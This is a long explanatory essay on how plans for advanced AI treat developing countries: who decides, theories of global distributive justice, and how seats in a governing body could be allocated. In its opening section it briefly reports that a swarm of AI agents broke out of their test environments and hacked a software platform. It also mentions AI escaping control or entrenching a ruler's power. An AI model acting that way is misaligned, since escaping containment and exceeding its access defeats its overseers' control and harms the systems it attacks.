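# Global South representation and fair distribution in planning for advanced AI

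## What a transition plan is and who makes one

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. It includes what developers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with about the same range of abilities as a capable person, and superintelligence, a system well beyond that level. The transition is the period in which such systems arrive and economies, governments and households adjust to them. A transition plan is any policy, proposal or company commitment meant to steer how these systems arrive and who bears the effects. Few such documents have "plan" in the title. Some are laws or declarations by heads of government, and several of the most consequential are posts on a company's website.

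Another common term is transformative AI, which *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes as technology capable of causing a social transition on the scale of an industrial revolution. The term is defined by AI's effects on society, whereas "advanced AI" is defined by what the systems can do. The difference matters for poorer countries. Models may do most office work well in San Francisco long before anyone in Kinshasa has a use for them, but they may also disrupt prices and jobs in Kinshasa before anyone there has used one.

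People plan for the transition now because parts of it have begun. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes a field in disarray. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that pursue a goal with little supervision) broke out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

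Governments need evidence to decide well, but if they wait for firmer evidence, it may come too late to act on. The Scientific Panel calls this the evidence dilemma, and adds that countries without their own computing infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing the chance to influence emerging standards.

People began planning for such systems before they existed. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described the danger of machines that escape human control and argued that anyone who built them should do so for the benefit of all humanity. Governments took up the subject together in 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. By 2025 the summit series had replaced "safety" with "action", and many attendees found the meeting closer to a trade show, according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). Most countries had little part in this. In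 2024 a UN advisory body examined membership in the seven most important AI governance initiatives and found that only the G7 members, all wealthy industrial states, belonged to all seven, while a hundred states belonged to none. The General Assembly then created the Scientific Panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) identifies the Dialogue as the first universal forum on the subject with an Assembly mandate. Both began work in 2026. In September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In November the UN and Barbados hosted a summit in Bridgetown, where Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

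### Who plans, and what each can decide

Writers on AI governance tend to say what "we" should do. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, found the word more than 400 times in one 600-page book on the subject. He objects that the parties with power over AI hold different kinds of power and may have little incentive to use it towards a common end. To judge a plan, a reader therefore has to ask what its maker can decide.

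A small number of companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies largely decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). This is an example of pacing, which means deliberately slowing or staging frontier development or release. On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The post discusses AI through three "lenses", commercial, national and human, and none is devoted to the gap between rich and poor countries. Companies can act quickly because few people need to agree, but a company cannot bind its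 rivals and can reverse its own commitments just as quickly.

The US and Chinese governments have authority over the firms that develop almost all leading models. Their territory also holds about nine tenths of the compute (specialised chips and data centres) in the 500 largest known AI clusters. They can regulate these firms, restrict exports and open or close markets. Neither has shown much interest in sharing that authority. The two countries have a narrow deal on AI incidents, but the White House science adviser told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has courted developing countries through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 signatories (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*), though that number does not show what members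 may decide.

Coalitions of other states can set conditions on their own markets, coordinate standards and put pressure on the two leading powers. The broadest recent attempt is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched in September. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, asks governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed it at launch. The coalition still has some leverage because it includes the Netherlands, home of ASML, which dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. French President Emmanuel Macron, who gathered signatures for a separate call, has argued that companies should have to accept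 that call's principles before they get market access.

UN bodies have the widest membership but little power to compel states to act. The Scientific Panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. Guterres wants states to develop the new risk framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would not be binding. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each hold a veto. Wide membership also slows agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes the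 difficulty to the same inclusiveness that gives the UN process its legitimacy.

Governments of poorer countries make plans too, mostly about the use of AI at home. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts about 13 African countries that had a national AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Such governments can regulate what companies sell within their borders and bargain as customers. The Prime Minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that a government could cut off a foreign developer's models in an emergency. It is doubtful that a small market could win that term on its own.

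### Three questions that plans run together

At the UN in September, Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who is accountable when it does harm (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). His questions are a better starting point than the phrase "for the benefit of humanity", which sounds like an answer but doesn't commit its user to a position on any of them. Someone assessing a plan mainly needs to ask whose interests count, who takes part in deciding, and who ends up with what.

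Setting a plan's aim involves deciding whose interests count. A government may count only its citizens' interests, give foreigners' interests less weight, or weigh everyone's equally. Two ideas from moral philosophy often guide this decision. One is the veil of ignorance, which means choosing the rules as if you did not know which person or country you would turn out to be. The other is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A planner can apply both without consulting anyone from the countries concerned.

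Who takes part in deciding is a procedural question. Representation means having someone with authority to speak or vote for you where others make the decision. Participation means helping to shape the agenda, the evidence or the decision, which a seat alone does not guarantee. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, had this distinction in mind when she told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to write.

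Distributional fairness is a test of results, namely whether the gains, losses and risks of advanced AI fall on people in proportions that planners can justify to them. Risks are included because one party's project may impose them on others who neither take part nor consent, an effect called a risk externality. The main way to distribute gains is benefit sharing, which means any deliberate effort to extend AI's economic and social benefits across borders.

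The single-page Finnish and Norwegian call does well on interests but less well on participation and results. It calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Participation was poor at launch, when the 20 states behind it included Kenya and South Africa but no other country in sub-Saharan Africa, and none in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. The total had reached 32 by 20 November, but the later signatories endorsed a finished text that they had not helped to write. The text also calls for countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, but does not specify how much money this would take or who would provide it.

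A plan can also fail in the opposite way, by giving countries benefits but no say in decisions. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency, because the country that supplies the benefit keeps control of the technology behind it. A ministry that relies on donated access to AI models to run its clinics is better off than before but also easier to coerce. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends partly on the ministry's alternatives, which an outside planner is badly placed to know.

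### The term "Global South"

Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The term is more political and economic than geographic, so it includes India, which is north of the equator, but not Australia, which is south of it. Some writers prefer "global majority", which does not cover exactly the same countries. Okolo and Raji use it for countries in these regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and "where communities have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". Their definition is based on a shared history, so a country does not leave the group just by growing richer.

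Governments also use the term as a political identity. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that AI would be part of India's "partnership agenda with the global South", a phrase that presents India as both a member of this group and its leader. Small states are often heard only when they take a common position with others. Developing states negotiate together at the UN as the Group of 77 and China, which delivered a joint statement at the Global Dialogue in July.

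The objection is that the category groups India and the Gulf monarchies with the least developed countries, the UN's classification for the poorest and most fragile economies. India builds its own models and is a huge market for AI companies, which gives it bargaining power. The United Arab Emirates is rich enough to buy computing power on a large scale. Low-income countries are in a very different position. Gill, citing the World Bank, reports that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to cyber incidents, while low-income countries have six. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai could fulfil a plan's promise to build one "for the Global South" without helping Malawi. China is even harder to classify because it negotiates alongside the Group of 77 but is one of the two leading AI powers. Okolo and Raji treat it as an exception.

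Nor do these countries want the same things. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected statements from the September debates:

| Country | Position on AI at the UN, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Barbados | Every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules |
| DR Congo | Backs a fund for building capacity; links AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt |
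| Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| Pakistan | Takes calls for pacing seriously, but pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance; limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models |

The disagreement extends to basic principles. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, but Uruguay, a member of the group, asked for AI based on human rights law.

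The term is still useful for discussing who takes part in decisions. Nearly all these countries depend on models that others build, test and can withdraw, and most have had little part in making the rules, so they have a common interest in who gets to decide. But the term is a poor guide to who ends up with what. To plan for distribution, planners need smaller groups, defined by income, language or the state of the electricity grid. They often need to look within countries too, since poor people in a middle-income country may gain as little as those in a poor one.

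### From technology to outcome

Transition plans mostly promise access, such as cheaper models, shared chips and free accounts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a longer path, from AI technology to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes. Technology determines what is possible. Access, through infrastructure, cloud services and programming interfaces, determines who could use it, but creates no economic value by itself. Adoption means that firms and public services build AI into their work. This takes skills, usable data and changed procedures, and cost, uncertainty and resistance hinder it. Diffusion is the uneven spread of AI from these first users across firms, sectors and countries. Effects on productivity and jobs appear in the economy as a whole only after diffusion.

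In an Indian programme for diabetic eye disease, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people, and thousands kept their sight because an existing care network gave patients follow-up treatment. In a district without eye clinics, the same software would have produced little beyond diagnoses. Gill made the general point in a United Nations press release (2026): "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

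A planner can use the chain to test a promise by asking which link it acts on and who will supply the rest. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give countries a basic level of computing power. This proposal acts on access, but the processors may stand idle if nobody pays for the electricity, local data and trained staff. The later links are the least certain. According to the Scientific Panel, relative employment has fallen by roughly 15 per cent among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show effects near zero. Both countries are rich, and economic research on AI tends to focus on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so any forecast for street traders in Lagos requires a lot of extrapolation.

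The chain leaves out influence. A country may have access to AI and adopt it widely while foreign companies set the standards and safeguards. The AI divide is therefore best understood as a gap in countries' ability to use, adapt, test and influence AI, not just in their access to it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, narrow the gap somewhat because the developer cannot revoke them. However, users can also remove their safeguards.

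AI can also harm countries at the start of the chain, which have no access or adoption and may be the least able to respond. For example, an AI agent can rob a bank in Barbados that has never bought an AI product. A plan that covers only the path from access to prosperity will miss those losses.

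## Deciding whose interests the plan must serve

If an AI agent robs a bank in Barbados, the bank has an obvious claim against whoever released the agent. It is less clear what a planner owes to people in another country who have lost nothing yet and do not know the plan exists. Philosophers give several answers, each of which would add something different to a plan: a payment for risk, a guaranteed minimum, a permanent share of the gains, or a change in who owns the technology.

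### The villager who never agreed

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If building superintelligence risks killing everyone, she shares that risk whether or not she agrees to the project. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

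The three authors ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change whatever view of justice a reader already holds, and do not defend a full theory of their own. Someone who gives little weight to economic equality can accept the point about the girl without becoming an egalitarian. It is enough to believe that people owe something to those they put in danger.

Under the Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people who bear risks from someone else's activities, covering the chance of harm as well as harm that occurs. Courts usually award damages after an accident, but that fails if the victims are dead or the party at fault cannot pay, and both would be true in an extinction. The sums are significant even when the risk is small. In a country of ten million people, roughly the size of Azerbaijan, a one in a thousand chance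 that everyone dies amounts to ten thousand expected deaths.

The principle gives no formula for a "commensurate" share. If a planner prices the risk by what people would pay to avoid it, the planner will owe a family in Zurich far more compensation than the girl's family, only because the Swiss family has more money. If the planner values every life equally, most of the compensation will go to poor and middle-income countries, because most people live there.

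Bostrom and colleagues caution that a developer who had to pay for every risk, but earned nothing from benefits to non-customers, might hold back from useful work. The result could be worse than if developers ignored both the risks and those benefits. A defender of a fast plan can therefore say that cures and cheaper goods will compensate the girl. This is a fair reply if the cures reach her village, so the plan should show how they will.

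Paying people for bearing a risk is also different from getting their permission. A neighbour who stores explosives in a shared cellar and sends everyone upstairs a monthly cheque has still not asked them. The principle is a reason to share gains, but whether the developer may run the risk at all is a separate question that depends partly on who takes part in the decision.

### The veil of ignorance as insurance

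John Rawls presented the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a thought experiment. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some of this ignorance is real, since nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. An extra dollar also benefits a rich person less than a poor one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Most parties should therefore want to give up part of a possible fortune in return for protection against missing out.

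Take two countries of equal population, each with an income of $10,000 a head. Advanced AI will raise income to $90,000 in one of them and leave the other where it is, and each has an even chance of being the winner. Measure wellbeing by the natural logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. With no agreement, each country's expected wellbeing is:

½ ln(90,000) + ½ ln(10,000) = ln(30,000)

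The gamble is worth as much to each country as a certain income of $30,000, although the average of the two outcomes is $50,000. If they agree beforehand to pool their incomes and split them equally, each gets $50,000 for certain, so the agreement is worth $20,000 per person to both. Even if the winner promises to hand over only $8,000, a tenth of its gain, the outcomes become $82,000 and $18,000, and the value of the gamble rises to about $38,400.

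Now suppose that one country has a nine in ten chance of winning. Its gamble is worth about $72,200 a head, so an equal split at $50,000 would leave it worse off. It would refuse any deal in which the winner paid the loser the same fixed sum whichever country won. Both countries could still gain from a contract that reflected the odds, with $82,000 a head for the favourite and $18,000 for the other country whatever happened. The weaker country would accept, because its gamble is worth only about $12,500 a head. But it would have to promise to pay the favourite $72,000 a head if the weaker country won, and it would end up with less than a quarter of the favourite's income.

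Insurance removes risk but preserves whatever advantage the parties already have. This weakens the argument for the poorest countries, because the real odds of winning are far from even. Bostrom and colleagues concede that some locations are less probable than others, and compute is already concentrated in the United States and China. The argument is strongest early, while the leaders still doubt they will win. The Windfall Clause, under which a company pledges in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, is an attempt to use that period.

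Rawls's own veil is stricter because it also hides the odds. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies this version to AI. People behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and perhaps under some human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong reading, they would insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Globally, this would mean that AI must benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

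Researchers have since tried the veil of ignorance exercise on real participants, but governments in actual negotiations know whether they own the data centres. The strict veil therefore guides only planners who already accept that everyone's interests count equally. For other planners, the insurance argument supports sharing only to the extent that they are unsure of winning.

### Very large gains and the pull of continuity

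If superintelligence made the world vastly richer, generosity would cost relatively little. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of world output would pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. They calculate that the economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. A state that grew richer still might give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life with 0.1 per cent of its GDP. Whether it gave 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent would then matter far less than whether it gave anything. Bostrom and colleagues call the aim of guaranteeing everyone a floor well above zero "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

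The argument is politically attractive because it requires only weak sympathy from the rich, but it also depends on the growth. World output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take two centuries. There is also no good reason to wait for them. Five per cent of the 2017 world economy, shared equally, would give each person about $530, which would change little for people in Zurich but a great deal for people in rural Malawi.

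Another of their aims, continuity, favours existing holdings. They want to keep two kinds of upheaval no larger than necessary. Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal, in the extreme case with one owner of everything. Permutation means that people's future rank depends less on their present rank, so those who are rich now may become poor. A continuous path also preserves the institutions that people need to make and enforce insurance bargains.

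Poor countries have good reason to fear the concentration of wealth and power. Wages are more evenly spread than income from capital, so if AI replaces labour, more income goes to a smaller group of owners. As for power, most people would rather be sure of running their own life than have a one in ten chance of running ten people's lives. Permutation, a reshuffling of who holds wealth and power, is less of a threat to those at the bottom. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues accept that a completely random reshuffle would be an expected gain for people who start out badly off. But they add that most advocates of redistribution want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor swapped places with the rich.

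The value of stability in a plan therefore depends on what the plan would keep stable. Malawi, for example, has an interest in working courts, contracts and safety nets, but much less in a rule that divides the gains from AI in proportion to present income, which would carry today's inequality into a far larger economy.

### Whether justice stops at the border

The longest-running argument about what rich countries owe poor ones also starts with Rawls. Within a country, he accepted economic inequality only if it worked to the greatest benefit of the people at the bottom, a rule known as the difference principle. He refused to apply it between countries. His *The Law of Peoples* (1999) instead gives well-ordered peoples, meaning those with liberal or at least decent institutions, a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to become well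 ordered themselves. The duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still relatively poor.

Rawls believed that a people's wealth comes mainly from its political culture and the industriousness of its members. He contrasted Japan, which has few resources and did well, with Argentina, which has many and struggled. He also cited Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in which the main problem was that governments failed to distribute the available food. Rawls thought money was often essential but could not repair unjust institutions by itself. His other argument, which Drew summarises in a set of slides, is that if two peoples freely choose different paths of development and one ends up richer, it seems wrong to tax it for ever to support the other.

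Rawls held that nobody deserves to be born into a rich or a poor family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators thought he should have condemned inequality between countries on the same grounds, since nobody deserves to be born on one side of a border either. The political theorist Charles Beitz also rejected the story of the two peoples because it treats a people as a single person who lives with his or her own choices, even though a child born into the poorer country made none of those choices.

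*An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (Pogge, 1994) responds to an earlier lecture in which Rawls had set out the same position. Pogge observes that it makes little difference whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but a great deal whether someone is born Mexican or American. He argues that Americans therefore have to justify their better prospects to Mexicans. He proposes a global resources tax. Each country would keep full control of its oil, ore and land but pay a tax on whatever it chose to extract, and the money would go to the world's poor. Humankind would in effect hold a minority stake in the planet, with a right to part of the proceeds but no say in management.

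The payments would be an entitlement, so donors could not demand political favours in return. If a corrupt government diverted the money, it could go through UN agencies or charities, and if that failed too, it would go to another country where it could do more good. In later work Pogge objected to the word "assistance" itself. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, Pogge (2004) calls it a serious error to think of duties to the poor mainly in terms of donations, because he thinks global economic rules help to keep poor countries poor. In *Moral universalism and global economic justice*, Pogge (2002) writes that most citizens of rich countries want their national economy to be under democratic control and free of life-threatening poverty, yet do not ask for either in the global economy.

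Advanced AI strengthens Pogge's side in one respect, because the more a country's income depends on who owns the leading models, the less its own political culture can explain that income. A well-run country could lose its call centres because of a product launch in San Francisco. But Rawls was right that institutions determine what a transfer achieves, as the Indian eye-screening programme shows. Beitz's *Global Egalitarianism*, written in response to the developing countries' demands for a new international economic order, likewise warns against expecting much from transfers without reforms inside poor societies.

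Tasioulas takes a middle position in *Global justice without end?*. He agrees with Rawls that the duty should have a cut-off but thinks Rawls set it too low, and that the duty should continue until people have an adequate standard of living. This may be the most usable version for a planner, because statisticians can measure living standards and nobody has to decide whether a society is "decent".

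### The case for favouring one's own citizens

A government may reply that it works for its citizens, who elect it, pay its taxes and live under its laws. *The Law of Peoples* adds that people learn to care about fairness by taking part in shared institutions every day, so sympathy is naturally weaker across languages and borders. It also holds that belonging to a political community is good in itself, which is a reason to leave peoples room to govern themselves. Finally, it argues that assets tend to deteriorate unless someone in particular is responsible for them, a point Pogge accepts when he leaves each country in control of its resources.

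These are good reasons for a government to spend its own money at home first, but not to endanger foreigners. Rawls defined a proper patriotism as one that defends a country's legitimate claims "while fully respecting the legitimate claims of other peoples". A health ministry may vaccinate its own population first, but it may not test the vaccine on foreigners without their consent. Similarly, a government can give domestic workers priority for retraining in its AI plan and still owe the girl in Azerbaijan something for the risk to her.

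The permission to put one's own citizens first also applies to every government. If the US government may put Americans first, the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo may put the Congolese first when it sets terms for its cobalt. A company that says it works for humanity as a whole can no longer use this permission to defend favouring one country's people.

### Claims from contribution and from past injustice

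Some claims to a share of AI's gains rest on having helped to make the technology. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, objects to portraying poorer countries as passive recipients of AI. They supply data, workers who label it, and minerals for the hardware, and they serve as test sites. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, used its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies. If these are contributions, a share of the gains looks more like payment these countries are owed than aid.

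Png answers the objection that companies have already paid for the labour and the ore by arguing that producers in the South do not set the price of their exports, which depends on demand in Northern markets. People usually receive no money for their data. This is a good argument for better wages, royalties and contracts, but a weaker basis for dividing the gains from AI as a whole. A model needs chips, data, engineers and electricity, and it fails if any one of them is missing. Every supplier can therefore claim that the entire value depends on its part, and the claims add up to several times what there is to share.

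Judging by contribution also leaves out people who supplied nothing, and they may be the poorest of all. On a similar problem, the essay *Natural Resources* argues that the proceeds of a global resource tax should reduce inequality in general, rather than just even out who holds resources. By that reasoning, the cobalt in a data centre is a good reason to collect money from the centre's owner, but not to send all of that money to countries with cobalt.

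Decolonial writers use the term "coloniality" for inequalities that began under colonial rule and outlasted it, for example in law, trade and ideas about whose knowledge counts. Png argues that the first industrial revolution relied on labour and resources from the colonies, and that AI is repeating the pattern because those already ahead are best placed to profit. Png is suspicious of generosity for the same reason, and quotes the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who thought that benefactors need an unjust order to go on being generous. This is a serious objection to epsilon-magnanimity, under which the poor might live on whatever fraction a very rich state chose to give.

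It is hard to work out from this history who owes how much to whom. The people who did the original wrongs are dead. Most people alive today would never have been born if colonial history had gone differently, so nobody can say what they would otherwise have had. Those who would owe compensation are also not the ones who will earn the most from AI. Portugal had a large empire but trains few frontier models, while China, which Western powers invaded, is one of the two leading AI countries.

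These objections work best against a demand for a single payment to settle old debts. Png is mainly concerned with institutions that still operate, and wants to redistribute resources, control of the agenda and decision-making power. Inclusion would not be enough, because a country can take part while the harm continues. Planners who reject reparations still have to answer Pogge, who deliberately avoided relying on past crimes and argued only from the accident of birth.

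### Whether future people outweigh present ones

Longtermists argue that a planner's main duty is to people who do not exist yet. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that present choices matter most for their effects on the distant future. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is 10²⁴. Their most restricted estimate, which assumes that humanity never settles space and that machines never become conscious, is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. The effects of most actions fade with time, but superintelligence may determine which of several lasting states the world enters. An AI that escaped human control, or a dictator who used AI to take over the world, might hold power for as long as civilisation lasted.

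They then compare costs, assuming that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1 per cent this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of the cases. That spending would reduce the risk by one in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the reduction is worth a billion lives, or 100 lives for every $100. Spending $100 on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives. On these figures, work on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as one of the best known ways of helping the poor.

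The result depends heavily on the inputs. If both percentages are 0.001, $100 saves only 0.001 lives, fewer than it would if spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill do this calculation and call such low numbers unreasonable, but they list their cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in the case. They also worry that it may be "fanatical" to let tiny chances of enormous benefits override benefits that are nearly certain. The argument also fails if the planner gives even modestly more weight to wellbeing now than to wellbeing later.

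Some philosophers deny that small improvements in many people's chances can together outweigh one person's grave claim. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people have duties to vote or to fight in a just war, although each such act helps any other individual only slightly. In a footnote they admit one possible difference, which is that none of their examples requires anyone to give up the chance to save many identified people. Closing a clinic to pay for safety research would mean giving up that chance.

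The argument is also less relevant to sharing than it seems, because it concerns how to spend money that would otherwise do good in the near term. Most of the money in AI comes from investors and pays for data centres, so a company does not help future generations merely by keeping its profits instead of sharing them. A plan that postpones sharing for the sake of future people should show that the money goes to safety. Greaves and MacAskill also claim a duty to put the far future first only where no serious moral constraint forbids it, and a ban on gambling with other people's lives could be such a constraint.

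### What a broad agreement could contain

Each view gives a planner a different task, and a different answer to when the task is finished.

| View | What the plan must do | When the obligation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Give a share to everyone it endangers, including people who never use AI | When the risk does |
| Insurance | Make binding promises to share before the winners are known | When the contract says |
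| Rawls | Help burdened societies to run their own affairs | At the cut-off, even if they are still poor |
| Beitz and Pogge | Treat inequality between countries as a matter of justice; for Pogge, give the poor a share by right | No fixed point |
| National priority | Serve citizens first, within limits on harm to others | The limits are permanent |
| Contribution | Pay fairly for data, labour and minerals | When the suppliers have had a fair price |
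| Reparation | Change who owns and controls the technology | When the inherited inequality has gone |
| Longtermism | Reduce the risk of lasting catastrophe | While worthwhile risk reduction remains |

Gabriel argues that planners should not wait for everyone to agree on one of these views. Even a person who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, and building powerful technology around it would be a form of domination. He looks instead for a global overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different religious or philosophical reasons. Gabriel was writing about the values of AI systems, but his idea applies easily to plans too.

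The most likely content is human rights, which can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but give little guidance on what to aim for, while rights to food, health care and education give more guidance but have less support. *A Global Resources Dividend* (Pogge, 1999) opens with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including the article that entitles everyone to an international order in which people can fully realise their rights. Governments that endorse that article have accepted, at least formally, that their duties extend to how the world economy works.

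Gabriel thinks talk of a consensus may be premature. He cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed on what the principles meant. Some people think fairness only rules out biased systems, while others think it also covers who gains and who loses. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in the debate. Six years later, the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights.

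The views in the table overlap somewhat. Almost all their proponents condemn a plan that puts outsiders in serious danger and offers them nothing. Most support some minimum for the very poor, although they disagree about its level and who should pay. They agree most widely that no single company, state or ruler should gain permanent control. Longtermists fear that such control would last, Rawls's followers fear that it would end self-government, and decolonial writers fear that it would complete a process that began with empire.

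People agree only on the minimum, so planners have to choose what to promise above it, and that choice often goes unnoticed in a plan's wording. In the rich world that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, a promise of $40,000 a year and a promise of 5 per cent of world output are worth the same at first. If the economy then doubles while the population stays the same, the share pays $80,000 and the floor still pays $40,000.

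## Giving developing countries a real part in decisions

Most people who draft plans for advanced AI live in a few rich countries, and they choose whether to promise everyone a fixed minimum or a fixed share of the benefits. To give other people a part in such choices, planners must decide whom to include and how much weight to give each of them.

### Who gets a say, and how much

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle suits advanced AI because a girl in Azerbaijan cannot opt out of a risk that an American company creates. But nobody can list the affected people in advance, since who is affected depends on what the decision-making body decides. For a technology with effects everywhere, a cautious reading of the principle would give everyone a say in every decision.

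A narrower rule gives a say only to those who must obey the result. It is easier to apply, because a treaty has a list of members, but laws often affect people who never accepted them. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels effect", in which EU law becomes a model for countries outside the EU, as happened with data protection and is now happening with the EU's AI Act. A Kenyan firm that sells an AI hiring tool in Germany has to comply with the Act, though no Kenyan had a vote on it. The narrower rule can also exclude too many people. If a treaty limited only American and Chinese developers, only those two governments would have a say, however much it affected everyone else.

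Powerful states tend to prefer to base membership on contribution, which usually means including the countries that host frontier AI companies and large data centres. These countries can carry out what they agree to. But membership then depends on what counts as a contribution, and if cobalt and data labelling count, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Kenya should be included too.

A plan can use different rules for different decisions. Everyone who would suffer from a catastrophe has a claim to help decide how much danger the world should accept. How inspectors should check a data centre is more technical, and it is reasonable to leave most of that decision to the states that have data centres.

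The planner then has to decide how to divide seats among countries. Suppose a new body has 100 seats for the 193 members of the UN. A country's entitlement is 100 multiplied by its share of member states, population or economic output, depending on which the body counts. The table uses rounded figures for 2025. Barbados has 280,000 people and an economic output of $8 billion; Nigeria has 240 million people and $290 billion; India has 1.46 billion people and $4.1 trillion; and the United States has 350 million people and $30.5 trillion. The world totals are 8.2 billion people and $117 trillion.

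| Country | Seats if states count equally | Seats by population | Seats by economic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 | 2.9 | 0.25 |
| India | 0.52 | 17.8 | 3.5 |
| United States | 0.52 | 4.3 | 26.1 |

Allocating seats equally among states would let each state hold one about half the time and give one Barbadian as much weight as 5,200 Indians. Allocating them by population would give India four times as many seats as the United States, while Barbados would have to share a single seat with almost 300 countries of its size. Weighting votes by economic output would give the United States over a hundred times Nigeria's weight, and a country that grew rich from advanced AI would gain votes on how to govern it.

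Developing countries have no common interest in one voting method, because Barbados does best when states have equal votes, while India and Nigeria do best when votes follow population. One compromise is to weight votes by the square root of population, which would give India about 72 votes for each Barbadian one. Another is to require a double majority, as the EU's Council does when it asks for 55 per cent of states with 65 per cent of the population. A third is to group countries into shared seats, as at the International Monetary Fund, where Barbados shares a director with Canada, Ireland and its Caribbean neighbours, and Canada has most of the group's votes. For decisions about shared danger, a double majority is probably the easiest to defend, since neither a bloc of tiny states nor a few very populous ones could pass a decision alone. It is unclear whether the United States would join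 such a body.

### The argument over invitations

Rich countries have often preferred to talk among themselves first. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post from shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Adan gives the main reasons for this preference and argues that policymakers underrate the reasons against it.

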